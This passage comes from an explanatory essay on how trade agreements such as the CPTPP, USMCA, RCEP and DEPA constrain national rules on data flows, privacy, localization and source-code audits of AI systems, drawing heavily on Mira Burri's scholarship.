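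Much of the extra length concerns cooperation. DEPA repeats the CPTPP's data rules, but its members excluded them from its dispute settlement. South Korea joined later, and Murillo (2026) reports in *País se incorpora al Acuerdo de Asociación de Economía Digital* that Costa Rica became a member in September 2026. Costa Rica has therefore accepted the CPTPP's wording on data without joining the treaty under which other governments could enforce it.

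### Burri's verdict on preferential agreements

Burri credits preferential agreements with quicker solutions, clearer provisions and often deeper commitments than the WTO could offer. Part of the clarity comes from how governments list their commitments on services. In most agreements led by the United States, a government must treat foreign services no worse than domestic ones unless it has listed an exception. A search engine is therefore covered without anyone having to decide where it fits in the 1991 classification of services. The EU was more cautious in its 2016 agreement with Canada, where an annex excludes new services that do not fit the old classification until the two sides negotiate to add them.

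She also found that preferential trade talks could settle disputes over culture that had blocked progress at the WTO. The United States, which had refused to compromise at the WTO, let Australia keep local content quotas on commercial television. Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador and Nicaragua kept little room for new media policies. Burri observes that Australia was the richest of the partners, and the contrast supports her point about unequal power. But Morocco and the Dominican Republic obtained concessions similar to Australia's, so wealth doesn't fully explain the difference.

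Burri objected to the resulting system of overlapping agreements, which have different members and different exceptions. They do little for data that has to move worldwide, and in her view they worsen the fragmentation of rules and the unequal distribution of wealth. A company that operates in Japan, Vietnam and the EU can face three of the designs in the table at once. Trade negotiators bargain across sectors, so a government may accept a rule on data in return for better access for its farm exports. Burri thought this was a poor way to solve a problem that involves privacy and free expression as well as trade. The talks were also as closed as the WTO's, so the public could not easily object.

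She traces the clause on encryption, like those on the liability of Internet providers, to industry lobbying. The CPTPP is a partial test of how much depended on American pressure. After the United States left, the remaining countries suspended the article on provider liability, which suggests that they had accepted it mainly to get a deal with Washington. They kept the data rules, though they could have suspended those too, so American power explains how the data rules were worded better than why they survived. Some countries may have wanted to avoid reopening a finished chapter, but Japan had supported far-reaching digital rules throughout and promoted them elsewhere.

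Burri still thought a multilateral forum "more sensible" for digital trade, because data rules work best when they are compatible everywhere. In the meantime, preferential agreements could serve as "governance laboratories", where governments try out rules that the WTO might later adopt. The WTO has not adopted any of the designs in the table, even in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce.

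## How much room to regulate do these rules leave governments?

Every agreement compared so far lets governments protect privacy in some form. The agreements differ in how much a government has to prove when another country objects, so the same data law can be safe under one agreement and hard to defend under another.

### The EU's privacy law before a WTO panel

Burri tested the WTO's exceptions on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR imposes heavy duties on anyone who handles personal data, and companies may send that data outside the EU only under certain conditions. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise, companies usually rely on contract clauses that the Commission has approved. Burri assumed for the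 sake of argument that these transfer rules breached the EU's services commitments, and asked whether the privacy exception in the GATS would justify them.

The EU would easily show that privacy is a permitted aim, but it would find it harder to show that its transfer rules are necessary, which in WTO law means close to "indispensable". Adjudicators weigh the importance of a measure's aim, and how much the measure contributes to it, against the harm to trade. A less restrictive alternative counts against the measure only if the government could adopt it without prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

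Burri thought the GDPR might fail, and drew several of her reasons from a 2016 study by Kristina Irion, Svetlana Yakovleva and Marija Bartl, which consumer and digital rights groups had commissioned. One problem is proving that the rules work. For fifteen years the EU let data flow to American companies under an arrangement called Safe Harbor, which relied heavily on voluntary measures, did not bind US authorities, and provided neither supervision nor remedies. A complainant could ask how much strict rules contribute to privacy if the EU waived them for such a large partner. The EU now has a better answer, because its Court of Justice struck down both Safe Harbor and its successor, the Privacy Shield.

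Burri considered it a "critical argument" that less restrictive measures might be available. She called the GDPR "excessively burdensome" in many ways, and thought other countries' data protection laws would make it hard to prove that privacy needed such strict rules. But a lighter foreign law helps the complainant only if it achieves the level of protection that the EU has chosen.

The charge of uneven treatment is harder to answer. If the EU refused a country an adequacy decision, or would not negotiate an arrangement like the one it gave the United States, that country could complain of arbitrary discrimination. In *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law* (Trade, Law and Development, 2025), Burri lists fifteen countries and territories with adequacy decisions. The American decision covers only companies that join a special framework. A country with similar laws but no decision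 could easily compare itself with those that have one, although the EU could reply that the country's companies can still use the approved contracts.

No WTO panel has ruled on the GDPR. Burri was pessimistic partly because governments had rarely succeeded in using the exceptions. She wrote in 2017 that only one measure had passed all the tests, an American ban on importing shrimp caught without protections for sea turtles. The Appellate Body accepted the ban in October 2001, after the United States changed how it applied it.

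Her count is defensible but strict. In *EC – Asbestos*, earlier the same year, the Appellate Body upheld a finding that France's asbestos ban was necessary to protect health. The ban did not need the exception, however, because the Appellate Body also reversed the finding that it discriminated against imports. In 2018, after Burri wrote, the Appellate Body let stand a finding that the exceptions justified American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. The record is therefore somewhat better for governments than she suggested, but all three cases concerned goods, and none required adjudicators to judge how much a restriction on data protects privacy.

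### More aims, but similar tests

The TPP's open-ended public policy exception lets governments pursue a wider range of aims than the GATS does. But its other conditions resemble the WTO test, which Burri considered "extremely hard to pass".

Burri also points out in Trade, Law and Development that the WTO forbids arbitrary discrimination "between countries where like conditions prevail", but the CPTPP leaves out those words. A government that treats two countries differently therefore has less support in the CPTPP's text for arguing that conditions in them differ. It could still argue that the different treatment is not arbitrary.

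Despite this open wording, New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found in 2021 that the CPTPP could restrict future Māori governance of data. New Zealand's later agreement with the EU lists Māori rights and interests among the aims for which New Zealand may regulate. The EU's 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore keeps the open wording but adds examples of legitimate aims, including online safety, cybersecurity, trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) and protection against disinformation. Such examples make it easier for a government to show that its aim is legitimate, but it must still justify how it pursues that aim.

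Burri was more critical of the TPP's privacy clause, Article 14.8. It requires each country to have a legal framework that protects the personal information of people who use electronic commerce, but it sets no minimum standard. Governments need only take into account the principles or guidelines of relevant international bodies. Under a footnote, a country can comply by adopting a comprehensive privacy law, privacy laws for particular sectors, or a law that only enforces companies' voluntary privacy commitments. A country could therefore comply without limiting what data a shopping site may collect, as long as it could punish the site for breaking its own privacy promises.

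Burri concluded that the treaty seemed intended to put trade ahead of privacy and might lower standards. The clause does not prevent a country from adopting a stricter law, and even a weak duty is an improvement for a country that had no privacy law. The danger comes from combining the clause with the duty to allow data transfers. If a government blocks transfers to a partner with weak protection, the partner can reply that its law meets the only standard the treaty sets.

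The USMCA is more specific, naming principles such as accountability and limits on data collection and use. Burri thinks these may go beyond American domestic law. Among the 465 agreements in her dataset signed between 2000 and November 2024, she counts 158 with provisions on data protection, of which 59 are binding.

### One hospital rule under four agreements

Suppose a country orders every cloud provider that serves hospitals to keep patient records on servers inside the country. A foreign provider with data centres elsewhere persuades its own government to complain. No country belongs to all four agreements, but applying each agreement to the same order shows where they differ.

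Under the GATS, the result depends first on what the country promised. If it never opened data processing to foreign companies, the order probably breaches nothing. If it opened the sector fully, the complainant can argue that the order discriminates in practice against foreign providers. The government must then show that local storage is necessary to secure compliance with its privacy law.

The complainant will propose alternatives, such as encryption with the hospital holding the keys, or a right to inspect servers abroad. The government can answer that a provider often has to decrypt records to process them, and that a foreign court might then order it to hand them over. Local storage only partly solves this problem, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls wherever it is stored. A blanket local-storage requirement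 would probably fail, but one limited to records that providers must decrypt would have a better chance.

The CPTPP bans localization directly, so a complainant does not have to show that the government promised to open the sector or that it discriminated. Rules for public hospitals are largely safe from challenge, because the electronic commerce chapter excludes information processed on a government's behalf. It is unclear how far this exclusion extends, and a private hospital that treats patients at public expense would be a difficult case. For other private hospitals, the government would need the public policy exception. It could cite an aim that the GATS does not list, such as keeping national control of health data, but a panel might not accept that aim as legitimate. The government would also have to explain why encryption or inspection would not be enough.

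The USMCA would give the government less room. Because its localization ban has no public policy exception, the government would have to rely on the general exceptions, which cover privacy and health but not national control of data for its own sake.

Under RCEP, the order would almost certainly stand, because the government itself decides whether local storage is necessary and the complainant cannot go to a panel. The availability of encryption could defeat the order under the other three agreements, but under RCEP the government does not have to convince anyone else that encryption is inadequate. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, warn that the footnotes granting this discretion make the obligations "more open to regulatory divergence or abuse".

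### Source code and audits of AI systems

The same health ministry may also want to know how hospital software reaches its decisions, but Article 14.17 of the TPP, which the CPTPP keeps, limits what it can demand. A government may not require the transfer of foreign software's source code (the instructions programmers write), or access to it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Software companies wanted this protection because they feared having to give up their technology to enter a market, especially China's.

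The rule covers only mass-market software. It does not apply to software for critical infrastructure, and a buyer may still negotiate access to the code in a commercial contract. A government may also require a company to modify its code to comply with the law. In 2017 Burri thought the rule's real effect was hard to predict.

Later agreements extended the source-code rule. The USMCA no longer limits it to mass-market software and adds algorithms, defined as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". But it lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. In *Digital Economy Agreements*, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer (2025) found source-code rules in all of the ten digital economy agreements concluded by November 2025 except DEPA.

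If the ministry wanted to audit a foreign AI program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, it could run the program on invented patients and check whether similar cases get similar rankings, without seeing the source code. If it demanded the code before hospitals could buy the program, it would probably breach the USMCA's rule unless the demand counted as a specific inspection. That exception fits an inquiry into a program that has harmed patients better than a routine check on every new product.

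How these rules apply to modern AI is also unclear. An AI system's behaviour depends largely on numerical weights learned from data, and neither the CPTPP nor the USMCA mentions weights. A company might argue that weights fall under the USMCA's broad definition of an algorithm, but a regulator could reply that they are not a sequence of steps.

In Trade, Law and Development, Burri argues that the exceptions to source-code rules are too narrow, because authorities may need access to the code to protect equality, privacy or consumers. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom allows more access, including when competition authorities or regulators responsible for users' safety online demand it. According to Burri and colleagues, Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said of the American rules in December 2023 that certain digital trade provisions, including those on source code,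 amounted to "policy suicide".

Khorana and Mahate see a wider risk that trade agreements will constrain AI rules that governments are still developing. They scored how prominent and how binding the provisions in 16 agreements are on five subjects that affect AI, such as data flows and server location. All 16 agreements address data flows, but only four address open government data and one addresses domestic data infrastructure. Governments have thus bound themselves more often on moving data than on building the public resources that AI development needs.

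Their index is a rough measure of regulatory freedom. It leaves out provisions on source code, so it cannot measure how much the agreements restrict audits. RCEP's localization ban also gets the top score for legal commitment, although each government judges for itself whether the ban's exception applies.

### Burri's later view

Governments have added many safeguards to digital trade agreements since 2017. Burri and Kholofelo Kugler studied them in *Regulatory Autonomy in Digital Trade Agreements* (2024), and Khorana and Mahate cite their findings on carve-outs, transition periods, exceptions and clauses that affirm a right to regulate. In *Trade, Law and Development*, Burri welcomes some of the results but calls the existing exceptions "of still uncertain value". She found no relevant case law on them, under the WTO or elsewhere.

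Her view of the EU has also changed. In 2017 she emphasized that the GDPR was burdensome and might fail before a panel. By 2025 she described the EU as the only party ensuring that trade agreements properly safeguard personal data. In 2017 she also treated data localization mainly as a barrier, though she allowed that some of the reasons for it might be legitimate. She now writes that it can serve censorship or protect citizens' freedoms. These positions are compatible, because a law can protect people well and still be difficult to defend at the WTO.

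Burri now worries that the attention to privacy has created a "false hierarchy" of rights that marginalizes free speech and equality. Her main example on speech is a USMCA clause on liability for harm caused by online posts. It bars governments from treating a platform as the author of a post unless the platform helped create it. The clause exports an American legal standard to countries with different traditions of free speech and makes it harder for them to hold platforms responsible for what users publish.

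Burri and colleagues find more flexibility in digital economy agreements. Most of the new provisions, including those on AI, call for cooperation without creating firm duties. The 2025 agreement between Singapore and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) also lets each party take measures it deems necessary to protect critical public infrastructure. The clause's examples include power grids and water systems, and a government might try to extend it to hospital networks.

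Some of these agreements have become stricter over time. DEPA's members originally excluded its data rules from dispute settlement, but a protocol in force since March 2024 removed that exclusion. Costa Rica has since joined, and other members can presumably enforce the rules against it.

### Should trade law deal with privacy at all?

Irion, Yakovleva and Margot Kaminski argue that data privacy does not belong in trade law. Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, an American think tank, has called global digital trade rules a "disastrous new constitution" for the world economy. Both objections have force because, once a complainant has shown a breach, the government bears the burden of justifying its privacy law to trade adjudicators. The prospect of a dispute may also discourage it from legislating. So far the threat is mostly potential, since the EU has kept the GDPR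 and other countries have adopted laws modelled on it.

The legal scholar Gregory Shaffer has argued for modest trade commitments that leave governments room to regulate data and AI. RCEP and much of DEPA are examples of such commitments. The drawback is that a foreign company cannot rely on a rule that each government interprets for itself.

Others want international law to do more about differences between national laws. The exceptions apply to one law at a time, so a company can face dozens of privacy laws that are each lawful but conflict with one another. Anupam Chander and Paul Schwartz have discussed minimum international privacy standards, possibly linked to WTO dispute settlement. Japan has had to manage such a conflict through its own law. It has an EU adequacy decision but also promotes a looser system for transfers among Asia-Pacific economies, so it forbids companies to use that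 system to send Europeans' data onward. In Trade, Law and Development, Burri writes that countries are unlikely to adopt a global privacy standard or remove privacy from trade law in the current political climate.

Poorer countries gain little from the freedom to regulate if they lack the staff and expertise to write and enforce data laws. Burri found only 27 agreements with digital trade provisions that include any of the least developed countries. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce exempts these countries from disputes for seven years and lets developing countries give themselves up to five years to implement particular provisions. It encourages richer members to help them assess what they need, but does not require them to.
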